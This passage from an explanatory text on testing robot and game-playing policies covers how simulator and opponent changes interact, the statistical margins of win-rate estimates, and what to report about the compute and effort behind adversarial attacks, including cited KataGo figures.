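Changing only the physics costs 10 percentage points, and changing only the opponents costs 20. If the losses simply added up, the robot would win 60 percent of real games against new opponents. It wins 40, so another 20 points come from the interaction:

$$(70-40)-(90-80)=20.$$

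A large loss from changing only the physics would be a reason to improve the simulator, and a large loss from changing only the opponents would be a reason to train with more varied partners. A large interaction between the two suggests that the policy needs to practice against new opponents under varied physics.

Measuring the interaction takes many games because it is calculated from four estimates, each with its own error. With 50 games in each cell, the margin of error is about 23 points, so the 20-point interaction could be due to chance. Running thousands of games in simulation would reduce the margin to about 18 points, and also raising the number of real games from 50 to 100 per cell would reduce it to about 12.

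The new opponents have to be the same in simulation and on hardware. The TRI LBM Team tested ordinary and altered conditions in both, but warns against directly comparing the results under altered conditions because the alterations differed between simulation and hardware. In a robot game, a tester can run the same frozen rival policy in both. The rival's motors may still make it move differently on hardware, as happened with the erratic racing drone, so the tester should record its movements and check that they match those in simulation.

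People are harder to include because nobody can run them in a simulator, though in table tennis a tester can replay their recorded shots.

Attackers trained in simulation can form a third column. If one wins in simulation but loses on the hardware, the weakness it exploited may exist only in the simulator, or the attacker's robot may have failed to carry out the attack. Recordings of that robot's movements can help distinguish these explanations.

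Simulated games can also reduce hardware testing, provided that real games are used to correct the simulator's errors. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to estimate real performance. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators with a betting method similar to the one above, so testers can check the results at any time. Relying on simulated scores alone would be unsafe, since Abuelsamen cites a robot-arm policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones.

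### Reporting the attack budget

A statement that no attacker beat the policy means little without an account of how hard the attackers tried. A report should include:

- the number of simulated steps or games, the computing power used, and that computing power as a share of what the victim's training used
- the cost of any earlier attacker or recordings that the attack started from
- the number of training runs, including failed ones, and the effort spent tuning them
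- the attacker's access to the victim's network, outputs and simulator
- the victim's settings, such as its amount of search, its randomness and its safety filter
- the physical limits and rules that applied to the attacker.

Estimates of the compute an attack needs can depend heavily on whether they include earlier work. For the May 2024 version of KataGo, the attack took 0.7 percent of the victim's training compute, or 9 percent if the earlier attacker is counted.

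The number of runs matters because training an attack can miss a weakness by chance. If five runs all fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Testers can also run the same attack on a policy with a known weakness. If the attack doesn't find that weakness within the budget, its failure against the new policy is poor evidence of robustness. Plotting the attacker's win rate against computing power also helps, but a flat curve doesn't prove that the attack has reached its limit, because an attack can stall and then succeed, as one on KataGo did.

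A human attacker's resources are practice time, expertise and access to recordings of the robot's play. The 100 volunteers who tried to topple the simulated ANYmal had five minutes each, but a professional preparing for a match could study a robot for weeks.
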